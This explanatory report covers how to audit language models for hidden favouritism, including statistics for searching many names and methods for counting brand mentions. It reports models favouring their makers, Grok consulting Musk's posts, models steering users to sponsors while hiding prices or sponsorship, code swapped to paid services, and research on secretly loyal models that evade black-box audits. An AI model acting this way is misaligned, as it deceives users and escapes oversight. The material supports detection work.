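# Auditing a language model for favouritism toward beneficiaries nobody has named in advance

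## What favouritism by a language model is, and what an auditor can observe

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies offer such models as assistants that answer questions, recommend products, write code and judge documents. In any of these tasks, a model can treat one entity (a company, product, person, institution or state) better than comparable ones. The model has a tilt if the difference is systematic and neither merit nor the user's request explains it. The entity that gains is the beneficiary, whether or not anyone intended the gain. An auditor looking for a tilt often has no candidate list of suspected beneficiaries.

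### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can get different answers. An auditor wants to know the output distribution, meaning the possible answers and their probabilities, but a single answer is only one draw from it. If a model recommends a certain bank in 30% of runs, an auditor learns little about that rate from one run, whether or not the bank appears in it.

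An auditor can estimate how often a model names an entity more precisely by repeating the test. If the model names the entity with probability *p*, the share of *n* independent runs that name it has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. Reducing that margin to 3 points takes nearly 1,100 runs.

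Favouritism can enter a language model during either of its two training stages or through its system prompt. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people or other models rate highly. The company running the product usually also adds a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that the user normally does not see.

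### Telling tilt from popularity and merit

Let *Y* be an outcome that an auditor can score, for example 1 if the model recommends an entity and 0 if it does not. The tilt toward entity *e*, relative to a matched alternative *e′*, is

*T* = E[*Y* | *e*] − E[*Y* | *e′*],

where E stands for the average over the model's random draws and over a stated set of prompts. Fairness audits measure a quantity of the same shape. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define the fairness gap of a classifier as the distance between its average predictions for two groups.

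Matched comparisons are difficult to construct. Suppose two invented accounting programs, Alder and Birch, have 60% and 20% of the market. An auditor asks a model 1,000 times which program a small bakery should buy, and the model names Alder 600 times and Birch 200 times. The 40-point gap could reflect favouritism, but it also equals the gap in market share, and a model could produce it just by learning how often people write about each program. If the bakery needs payroll and only Alder offers it, naming Alder more often is good advice. To isolate favouritism, the auditor has to hold both popularity and merit constant, for instance by writing one product description and attaching Alder's name to it in half the runs and Birch's in the other half. If the model recommends the product in 70% of runs under Alder's name and 55% under Birch's, the description cannot explain the 15-point difference.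 That difference may still not be favouritism, since a name can carry real information, such as a record of good customer support.

An auditor's finding can depend heavily on the baseline, the rate they would expect if the model had no tilt. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on coding tasks that call for an outside service. In cloud hosting, Amazon's services appeared in more than 30% of the code and Microsoft's Azure in 2%. Amazon held 32% of the cloud market and Azure 23%, so Amazon got roughly its share and the anomaly is the near absence of Azure. A plain count, with no baseline, would have pointed to Amazon as the favourite. Market share is only a rough baseline here, because the prompts asked for code that uses open-source services, and a provider's share of the cloud market is weak evidence of how well it suits such a request.

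### The forms a tilt can take

The most obvious way a model can favour a beneficiary is by naming it. An auditor who only counts names will miss other forms of favouritism. A model can name every rival but put one first, or describe the same feature as "robust" in one product and "heavy" in another. It can also excuse one firm's data breach as an isolated lapse while treating a similar breach at another firm as a sign of carelessness.

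A model can favour a provider in the code it writes without giving the user any recommendation to read. Zhang and colleagues began studying this after one of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a speech-recognition script and the model replaced the free service in it with a paid one from Google. They then collected 571,057 answers to prompts that already contained working or slightly damaged code. In 11,582 of them, about 2%, the model had swapped the user's service for another provider's. Google's services were the most common replacements, and Microsoft's were replaced most often. In a small accompanying user study, 87% of participants failed to notice the swap and accepted the code.

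Omissions are even harder to detect. A model can help an entity by leaving out a cheaper rival, an unfavourable price or the fact that someone is paying. The answer then contains nothing to count, so the auditor has to know what a complete answer would have included.

### Where a tilt comes from

Much of a model's favouritism probably begins with the training text. When a model writes about a field, it is more likely to name an entity that appears often in tutorials or reviews. But if market share is any guide to frequency, the cloud figures show that frequency cannot explain all of the favouritism. Zhang and colleagues suspected that data processing and later training also contribute, but they could not separate the causes without access to the training text. Post-training can also shift brand choices, because a model learns to repeat what its raters rewarded.

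Another source is the information a model has about its own maker. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them place one of two model names beside each word. On the ChatGPT website, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose in its own favour for 90% of the words when the rival was Claude and 98% when it was Gemini. Through the API, the interface that programmers and most researchers use, the figures fell to 51% and 53%, no better than chance. Adding a line to the system prompt stating that the model was ChatGPT brought them back above 90%. A line falsely stating that it was the rival almost completely reversed the preference. Pairing words is quite different from giving advice, but Lehr and colleagues also found the effect in evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies, and across their experiments it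 extended to the models' companies and chief executives.

The best-known case in a deployed product is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The displayed reasoning included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and the model answered "Israel". Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long reply with a table of arguments. In *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025),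 the news agency AFP reported seeing the model also turn to Musk's views when asked whether humans should colonise Mars.

The system prompt, which Grok printed on request, did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the behaviour followed from two facts available to the model, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers must not rest on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI also said that it did not want this behaviour as policy and was working on a fix to the underlying model. By xAI's account, then, nobody had chosen Musk as the beneficiary. The searches show that Grok consulted Musk's posts, but nobody in these reports measured how far its answers moved toward his views. Measuring that would take many runs and a comparison with answers given without the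 search.

### Beneficiaries named only in a product's prompt

The company that runs a product can also write the beneficiary into the system prompt. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond to such an instruction when acting as the assistant on a flight-booking website. In each trial, the system prompt listed three randomly chosen airlines as sponsors and contained a mildly worded request to favour them, such as "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". The model then had to suggest one of two comparable flights to Mumbai, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or another at $500 to $699. Grok 4.1 Fast suggested the sponsored flight in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Eighteen of the 23 models suggested it more than half the time. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, a standing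 preference for some airline cannot explain the result.

Wu and colleagues also had customers ask for a specific flight on an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The models stated no false facts about the flights, but when they mentioned the sponsored one, they withheld the price in 21% of cases on average and the sponsorship in 65%. A model that showed little favouritism in one way could show a lot in another. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, was among the least inclined to recommend the sponsor, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned the flight.

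A second team, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), repeated the work in *Just Ask for a Table* on ten newer open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and two models from OpenAI. They found sponsored recommendations in an average of 47% of trials for the open-weight models and 53% for the OpenAI models, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. Their first attempt gave a rate of 4.7%, because the model they used to classify the answers ran out of its allotted tokens before reaching a verdict. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the average for the open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, so an auditor who phrased every question that way would have found almost no favouritism.

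The booking website was invented, and the results do not show that any company gives such instructions. Official documents describe a different kind of advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists labelled sponsored units in products such as ChatGPT, and a promise by Anthropic that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. An auditor who tested the same models through the API with no system prompt could not have discovered the sponsors, because their names appeared only in the website's instructions. GPT-4o's preference for itself disappeared under the same conditions. Finding no favouritism in a model tested this way therefore does not show that the products built on it are free of favouritism.

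### Tilts that someone installs and hides

A secret loyalty is favouritism that someone installed on purpose and did not disclose. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the beneficiary the "principal", which may be a state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor. Because the loyalty is concealed, people can't see it and object to it as they could with an open one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, contrast secret loyalty with "singular" loyalty, their term for AI systems that openly answer to one leader, as a robot army might obey a head of state.

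*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes two dimensions along which secret loyalties vary. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the model acts on the loyalty, from only when a prompt contains a particular password to every conversation that involves the principal's interests. Action breadth is the degree to which the model chooses its own means, from producing one fixed output, such as a particular flaw in code, to doing whatever would serve the principal in the situation.

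In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user had expressed extreme views of a kind that would help that politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of those where the user's views would help a different politician. In ordinary conversations, their output stayed very close to that of the original models. Auditors who did not know which politician the models favoured had little success.

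Tilt is an average, so if the activation condition holds in a fraction *q* of an auditor's prompts, and the tilt under that condition is *d*, the auditor measures a tilt of about *q* × *d*. If *d* = 0.7 and one prompt in a thousand meets the condition, the measured tilt is about 0.0007. That is far too small to notice in any practical number of runs, and repeating prompts that do not meet the condition does not help.

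### Levels of access

An auditor's access depends on the developer or the company that runs the product. With black-box access, the auditor can send prompts and read the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because repeated queries are easy and show how the system behaves. From the answers alone, an auditor can establish that the model shows favouritism on the prompts tried, but can rarely tell where it came from.

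Token probabilities show the same behaviour in finer detail. Suppose the probability that a model begins its answer with a certain company's name is 0.002. An auditor who only reads answers will see the name once in 500 runs on average, whereas one who can read the probabilities finds it in a single query. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count this as grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the model's internals, and note that it reduces the variance of measurements. The gain is smaller for long answers because each probability applies only to the next token after one exact text. If a name could appear anywhere in ten paragraphs, the auditor still needs to sample answers.

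*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" in a second sense, to mean access to the deployed product without the weights: the system prompts in use, the logs, the document stores that the model draws on and the records of its tool calls. A company that builds on someone else's model typically has this access. It matters for sponsored answers because an auditor who could read the system prompt would immediately see a sponsor named there, while an auditor who had the complete weights but not the system prompt would miss it.

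With white-box access, the auditor has the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and can observe its internal activity as it answers. The auditor can then compare the model with its base model, look for internal signals tied to a particular entity, or train the model further and watch what changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes the training data separately, under "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and company documents. With the training data, an auditor could count how often each name occurs, a figure Zhang and colleagues lacked, or look for planted examples. Outside parties seldom get this much access, and often have only the API, at the developer's discretion.

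More queries can help an auditor more than deeper access to the model. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups in the predictions of small classifiers. But access to internal layers was decisive for detecting a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. The first result is encouraging for black-box audits of favouritism, since a tilt toward one entity is also a gap between averages. However, the classifiers had only five inputs, and the auditor already knew which two groups to compare. An auditor without a list of candidates has to find the favoured entity before estimating the gap.

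## The case for and against a list of suspects, and the statistics of searching without one

### The case for listing suspects

An audit is simpler when the auditor can name the likely beneficiaries beforehand and test them one at a time. The May 2026 essay that distinguished activation breadth from action breadth argues that this is practical for secret loyalties, because someone has to install them and few people have both the motive and the means. The essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects: senior officials of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, the United States and its allies, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training systems raises the number to perhaps 500 to 2,000. These are one writer's rough estimates, but an auditor could work through a list of either length.

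The essay also says a loyal model is likely to misbehave in fairly predictable ways. If the suspect is a head of state under sanctions, for example, an auditor can write realistic requests for advice about sanctions and see whose side the model takes. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, recommends much the same procedure, in which auditors draw up a prioritised list of principals, write scenarios that affect those principals' interests, and use matched controls, such as the same scenario with a comparable person's name.

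Without controls, an auditor cannot tell how strong the evidence from a result is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the arithmetic for safety tests in general. If a test provokes bad behaviour in 90% of runs on an unsafe model and 10% of runs on an acceptable one, a single run without bad behaviour cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the rate on acceptable models is 85%, the factor is only 1.5. A loyalty test that gives a positive result for nearly every politician's name would be just as uninformative.

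*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* offers another reason for a targeted search. A model that is loyal to someone must represent that person differently from other actors and give their interests special status, so auditors can look for signs of loyalty instead of for anything unusual. This requires auditors to know what loyalty looks like, but not the beneficiary's name.

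In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider systematic ideological bias, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, straightforward to detect because it shows up consistently when evaluators repeatedly prompt a model on politically sensitive topics. They do not extend this claim to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when triggered, or to models that scheme for an attacker. They also warn that any such evaluation involves a contested judgment about what counts as neutral. Prompts about politics would not reveal non-political favouritism, such as a preference for one accounting program over another.

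### What a candidate list leaves out

The argument for a candidate list assumes an attacker whose name the auditor would recognise, but favouritism can also arise by accident, without an attacker. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, analysed data from Ranqo, a company that tracks how AI search engines present brands. When the questions did not mention the brand, global household names appeared in 73% of answers on the first run, established mid-sized and regional brands in 44%, and niche brands in 11%. Popularity and merit must account for some of this gap, and the top group contained only 11 brands. Any part of the gap that is favouritism benefits companies that nobody would list as attackers.

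Even when a tilt is deliberate, the attacker's name may never appear in an answer. Banerjee and Aarne describe a trader who poisons training data so that a model overrates certain securities or a whole sector, and buys those assets before the advice spreads. They doubt the scheme would pay, given the effort and risk, but an auditor checking 25 officials and executives would miss it. A company could also gain through a subsidiary, a supplier or a product sold under another name. The beneficiary could even be a category of companies, as when a model steers homeowners from gas boilers to heat pumps and so helps every heat-pump maker without naming any of them.

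The length of the list also depends on who the auditor thinks might attack. Banerjee and Aarne include terrorist organisations, as well as AI agents that tamper with their successors' training. The essay's list covers neither. An attacker who can guess which names are on the list can also work through an unlisted front.

An audit may miss favouritism even when it tests the right name. Lamerton and Roger ran an audit that used the favoured politician's name but not the activation condition, and the results for that politician did not differ meaningfully from those for alternatives. A candidate list is a sensible way to check for a few serious threats, but a clean result covers only the listed names in the situations tested.

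### Testing thousands of names at once

Without a candidate list, an auditor can collect every entity that appears in a model's answers and compare each mention rate with a baseline. Among thousands of names, some will exceed the baseline by chance and look favoured. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparison problem.

A significance test produces a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. An auditor who flags every name with a *p*-value below 5% will flag about 500 of 10,000 names even if the model favours none of them. Suppose the model favours 20 of the 10,000, and the test detects each of them with 90% probability. The auditor can expect 18 correct flags and 499 false ones, so more than 96% of the flagged names are mistakes. Even with a short list of 25 names, tested independently at the 5% threshold, the chance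 of at least one false alarm is 72%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 names, the auditor flags only those with a *p*-value below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of at least one false flag at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, but it also makes weaker, real favouritism easier to miss.

For a first search, an auditor can usually tolerate a few false leads as long as most leads are good. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, devised a procedure for this purpose. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged names that were flagged by chance, counted as zero if there are no flags. To hold it at a chosen level *q*, the auditor sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

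*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ (*k*/*m*) × *q*.

The auditor then flags the *k* names with the smallest *p*-values. With 10,000 names and *q* = 5%, the fortieth-smallest *p*-value has to be at most 0.0002, which is 40 times the Bonferroni threshold. If 40 names pass, about two at most are likely to have passed by chance. If the model favours nobody, the chance of flagging any name is at most 5%, the same limit as with Bonferroni.

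Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the difference with 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. Three results passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. The reduction in deaths had the fourth-smallest *p*-value, 0.0095, and did not pass. Under their own procedure, the threshold for the fourth-smallest *p*-value was 0.013, so the reduction in deaths passed too.

Their proof assumes that the tests are independent, at least for the names the model does not favour. But names in the same answer are not independent. If a model recommends three banks, including one leaves less room for others, while a company and its main product tend to appear together. An auditor can check how much this matters by randomly splitting the prompts given to one model into two halves and running the whole procedure as if the halves came from different models. Since both halves come from the same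 model, any name the procedure flags is a false alarm.

The correction also has to count every name tested, including those the auditor found uninteresting and left out of the report. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections across all the comparisons it runs.

### How many answers a long list requires

A stricter threshold requires more data, but the increase is smaller than one might expect. Witte, Elston and Cardon (2000), in *On the Relative Sample Size Required for Multiple Comparisons*, worked it out for medical and genetic studies. Suppose an auditor compares two sets of answers, called arms, one from the model under audit and one from a comparison model. To detect a rise in mention rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a Bonferroni correction for *m* names, each arm needs about

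*n* = (*z*₍α/m₎ + *z*₍β₎)² × 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

answers. Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, α is the overall chance of a false alarm, β is the chance of missing a real rise, and *z*₍x₎ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *x*.

For a rise from 2% to 3%, the last factor in the formula is 0.04875/0.0001, or 487.5. With a one-sided test at 5% and 90% power, which means a 90% chance of detecting the rise if it exists, the two *z*-values for one suspect are 1.645 and 1.282. Their sum squared is 8.56, so each arm needs about 4,200 answers. For 10,000 names, the first *z*-value rises to 4.417 and the squared sum to 32.5, so each arm needs about 15,800 answers, 3.8 times as many as for one suspect.

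| Names tested | Threshold for each name | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4,200 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 8,400 |
| 2,000 | 0.000025 | 13,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 15,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 21,300 |

The required sample size grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of names. Witte and colleagues found that going from one comparison to 100,000 increases it less than sixfold at 80% power.

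This saving depends on using the same answers to test every name, as an auditor can when counting names in free text. Two arms of 15,800 answers are then enough to test all 10,000 names. If each name needs its own pair of arms, as it might in a name swap, the number of answers rises with the length of the list. At the rates in this example, testing just 25 suspects separately would take about 420,000 answers. Controlled tests often look for larger effects and so need fewer runs, but the total still grows with every name added.

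Witte and colleagues also caution that the size of the effect and how common the outcome is can matter more than the number of comparisons. This is a serious limit here, because 10,000 names cannot all have a mention rate of 2%. If each answer names five entities, the average rate across 10,000 names is 0.05%. Detecting the same proportional rise, from 0.05% to 0.075%, takes about 171,000 answers per arm for one suspect and 649,000 for 10,000 names. Testing the full list therefore takes less than four times as many answers as testing one name, while the drop in mention rate from 2% to 0.05% multiplies the number needed by 41.

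### Separate data for discovery and confirmation

Benjamini and Hochberg assumed that the researcher knows the hypotheses before seeing the data. An auditor without a candidate list has to take the names to test from the model's answers. The auditor may also decide during the audit to merge two spellings or treat a product as part of its parent company, and each such choice is another chance for a false positive.

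The usual solution is to divide the data. The auditor uses one set of prompts for discovery, freely regrouping names and following hunches. Before looking at a second set, the auditor writes down the flagged names, how to count them and what would confirm the finding. Benjamini and Hochberg suggested their procedure for this kind of screening, since too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase.

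In the example with 20 favoured names, a discovery round at an uncorrected 5% threshold leaves 18 real beneficiaries and 499 false ones. If the auditor tests these 517 names on new prompts, again at 5%, about 16 real and 25 false beneficiaries remain. A Bonferroni correction for 517 names would remove nearly all of the false ones, but keeping 90% power would then take about 12,200 new answers per arm. With the 4,200 used for discovery, the total is slightly more than the 15,800 needed for a single corrected test. Dividing the data therefore does not reduce the number of answers needed, but it lets the auditor use the first set to fix the names and rules before the second test.

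The second set also gives a fairer estimate of the tilt's size. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers and flags every name with an observed mention rate above 3%. A name whose true rate is 2% will be flagged only if chance raises its observed rate by more than half. Its rate on new prompts will probably fall back toward 2%, so the auditor should report the size of a tilt from the second set alone.

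Confirmation shows only that a difference is real. An error in the baseline will carry over from the first test to the second.

### Why the prompt is the unit to sample

The sample sizes above hold only if every answer is independent. Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent, because the same prompt makes the same names more or less likely each time. Asking for the best bank in Zurich 100 times reveals a lot about how the model answers that question, but very little about its bank recommendations in general.

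Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Suppose an auditor draws *n* prompts and collects *K* answers to each. Let *V* be the variance between prompts in the true mention rate, and *W* the average variance between answers to the same prompt. The variance of the estimated mention rate is then

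(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

Adding prompts reduces both terms, but adding repeats reduces only the second. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

The limit can be much tighter for names. A brand might appear in every answer to 2% of prompts and in no answer to the rest. If an auditor collects 100 answers to each of 158 prompts, each prompt supplies only one independent observation of that brand. The auditor then has 158 independent observations, rather than the 15,800 that would apparently be enough to search 10,000 names. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points, ten times what the formula for independent answers would give, and a rise from 2% to 3% would be too small to detect.

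Real data lie between this extreme and independence. Kumar looked at combinations of a brand, a prompt and a search engine that Ranqo had tracked for at least three runs. The brand never appeared in 63.2% of them and always appeared in 14.3%. Some of these combinations would probably have varied with more runs.

In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put consumer questions to four AI search engines up to ten times within a day. They measured the overlap between pairs of answers as the number of brands named in both divided by the number named in either. Overlap averaged 0.48 for consumer electronics and 0.33 for sporting goods, but it exceeded 0.8 for some prompts and stayed below 0.2 for others. These results are compatible with Kumar's, though they seem at first to show the opposite, because the overlap measure ignores brands absent from both answers, while Kumar's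 figures include many small brands that hardly ever appear.

An auditor can express the loss of information as a design effect. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, then *K* answers to each prompt carry as much information as *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent answers. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 give an effective sample about 29% of the nominal size. However large *K* is, the answers to one prompt can't carry more information than 1/ρ independent answers, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand repeats carry less information than two independent answers.

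Different prompts can also be related. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark it examined. An auditor who writes 20 templates and fills each with 50 city names should therefore group the results by template rather than treat them as coming from 1,000 independent prompts.

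Auditors still need several answers to each prompt if they want to know which prompts bring out favouritism. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises researchers who take a single answer as typical of a prompt and so mistake random variation for an effect of the wording. To estimate average favouritism over many situations, auditors should usually spend most of the budget on new prompts.

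Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the most probable tokens even more likely, is not a good way to remove the randomness. At the lowest setting, a model whose first word is a certain bank's name 30% of the time may never name it, so the auditor loses the difference in rates that could have revealed favouritism. Miller also shows that lowering the temperature can increase the variance between prompts, which triples in one true-or-false example.

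When an auditor adapts each question to the previous answer, the unit is larger still. Kaur counts a campaign of 100 such questions as one trial because the questions depend on one another. An independent repeat requires starting again with a different operator or random seed.

### The cost of covering situations

The auditor decides which prompts belong in the population, and even small choices of wording matter. Jack, Lehman and colleagues at the company Unusual tested two models with web search on requests such as "best CRM" (customer relationship management software) in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026). The overlap between recommended brands was 0.50 to 0.61 when they repeated the same prompt, 0.29 when they changed only the wording, for instance to "top CRM", and 0.135 when they added a condition such as a country or a type of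 company.

The last figure partly reflects good advice, since a small start-up and a large manufacturer need different software. The study also had only about 20 base requests. Still, an auditor who asks only one version of each question could easily miss a brand that the model favours in another version. The kind of question matters too, since in Kumar's data tracked brands appeared in 23% of answers to broad questions about what to buy, but in only about 11% of answers when the user described a particular problem or use.

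Adding kinds of task requires far more answers than adding names. Suppose a tilt might appear in only one of 50 kinds of task, and the auditor wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% there. Testing 10,000 names in each kind of task makes 500,000 comparisons. Correcting for that many, rather than for 10,000, raises the requirement from about 15,800 independent answers per arm to 20,500, an increase of 30%. But the auditor needs 20,500 for each of the 50 kinds of task, or more than a million per arm.

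An auditor can reduce the number of trials needed by pooling similar tasks, at the risk of diluting a tilt that appears in only one of them. Even seeing a rare behaviour once takes many trials. By Kaur's calculation, if a behaviour occurs in one of 10,000 independent trials, the chance of missing it entirely falls below 5% only after nearly 30,000 trials. This assumes that the trials are drawn from the situations in which people use the model. If a tilt appears only when the model drafts procurement rules, and the auditor's prompts are all shopping questions, finding no tilt places no limit on how large it could be.

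## Counting which names appear in a model's free answers

An auditor without a candidate list can ask a model ordinary questions, count the names in its answers and look for any that come up more often than expected. In this method, called entity-frequency anomaly detection, the auditor writes prompts that name nobody, samples many answers, extracts every name, merges different forms of the same name, computes mention rates, sets a baseline, and ranks the names by how far their rates differ from it. A mistake at almost any step can make the model appear to favour someone it doesn't, or hide real favouritism.

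### Writing prompts and collecting answers

A name in the question is likely to turn up in the answer, so the prompts have to leave names out, which is easy to get wrong. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured how often three AI systems named 50 brands in five industries. The first version described its 250 prompts as free of brand names, but 55 of them named one of the 50 brands, mostly in questions that compared two rivals.

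In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) based their prompts on Google searches made in Italy. They collected search phrases about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, kept those that named no brand, and sampled them at random across levels of search volume. A language model then turned each sampled phrase into a question, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. The resulting 80 prompts probably reflect what people ask better than questions an auditor invented would. But nearly all of them ask for help with a purchase, so they could not reveal favouritism in, say, code or political advice.

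Monaco and colleagues asked each of 80 questions on its own and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer. They ran each version ten times with web search on and ten times with it off, on each of three engines: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. This produced 19,200 answers, all collected on 14 October 2026.

A single day can be a poor sample. Schulte and colleagues found that the brands in AI search results overlapped by only 45–59% from one day to the next. They recommend at least seven runs per prompt per day, averaged over two to four weeks. Averages over many prompts seem much steadier. Żatuchin repeated 250 prompts after about seven months, requesting the same model versions, and the rank correlation between the brands' old and new average mention rates was 0.994. Varied prompts therefore probably matter more than a long collection period for a search across many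 names.

### Turning text into counts

The simplest way to find names in text is to search for them from a list, but short names can produce false matches. Żatuchin's first program searched for each brand as a string of letters, so it counted "they", "key" and "journey" as mentions of the consulting firm EY. It recorded EY in 2,912 answers. Requiring whole words and capital letters cut that number to 437 and moved EY from first to sixth among the ten consulting firms. An auditor using the first count to look for an unexplained favourite would have put EY at the top of the list. Even the corrected program can mistake the tax firm H&R Block for the payments company Block if the answer sets "Block" in bold.

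A fixed list also misses any beneficiary that nobody thought to include. Monaco and colleagues instead had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, list every brand in each answer. In the 30 answers they checked by hand, 151 of the 157 extracted names were correct, and the model had missed two brands. That is a good result, but 30 answers are too few to show whether the errors fall mainly on certain kinds of names.

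Jack and colleagues used two extraction models from different developers and counted a brand only if both found it. On average, only 62% to 69% of the brands listed by either model appeared on both lists. Requiring agreement removes many false names, but it also lowers the counts, perhaps most for obscure brands that one model does not recognise.

The auditor then has to decide which names belong together. Monaco and colleagues merged spellings and product lines by hand. Grouping names by owner is harder, because the right level depends on the question. Żatuchin did not count Amazon's cloud service, AWS, as a mention of Amazon, since the study concerned Amazon as a retailer. An auditor who suspects favouritism toward the company would count it. If a model slightly favours each of 20 brands with one owner, the favouritism may stand out only in their total. It therefore helps to count brands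 and owners separately, as long as the correction for false discoveries includes both sets of tests.

Empty answers can also distort the counts. Żatuchin's first round had 136 of them, all from GPT-5.2, and 83 were replies to comparison questions. Leaving them out measures how often a brand appears when the model answers, while counting them as answers without a brand measures how often a user would see it.

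### Mention rates, positions and concentration

The mention rate is the share of answers that name an entity at least once. Entities with the same mention rate can differ greatly in how prominently they appear. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, had six models list up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model and category. For cordless drills, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list, so all five had a mention rate of 100%. To distinguish them, Malthouse and colleagues gave a brand 1 point for first place in a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, with 0 for absence. DeWalt had the highest average score.

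A model may mention one brand most readily but finally choose another. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), the brand a model gave when it had to name just one appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists but was its final pick only 31% of the time. An auditor should therefore record mentions, positions and final choices separately where the answers allow it.

Some studies summarise the whole distribution of names in one number, the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If *n* providers have counts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, sorted from smallest to largest, the index is

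*G* = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ).

The index is 0 if all the counts are equal. If one provider out of five gets all 100 mentions, it is (10 − 5 − 1) × 100 / (5 × 100) = 0.8. The maximum is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it depends on the number of providers compared.

Zhang and colleagues used this index in their study of code. They defined 30 programming scenarios and listed at least five services for each in advance, along with the library names and web addresses that would identify them in code. They then had seven models write programs from scratch, 20 times per prompt. The median Gini index was 0.80. The most extreme case was speech recognition, where 98.6% of the answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so these figures are out of date, but the study is still a useful example of the method. Listing the services in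 advance makes labelling easy, but it misses any service that isn't on the list.

A high Gini index does not identify a beneficiary, or even show that there is one. In one email scenario, 80.4% of GPT-4o's programs used SMTP, the standard protocol for sending email, which no company owns. The index would also stay the same if two providers swapped shares.

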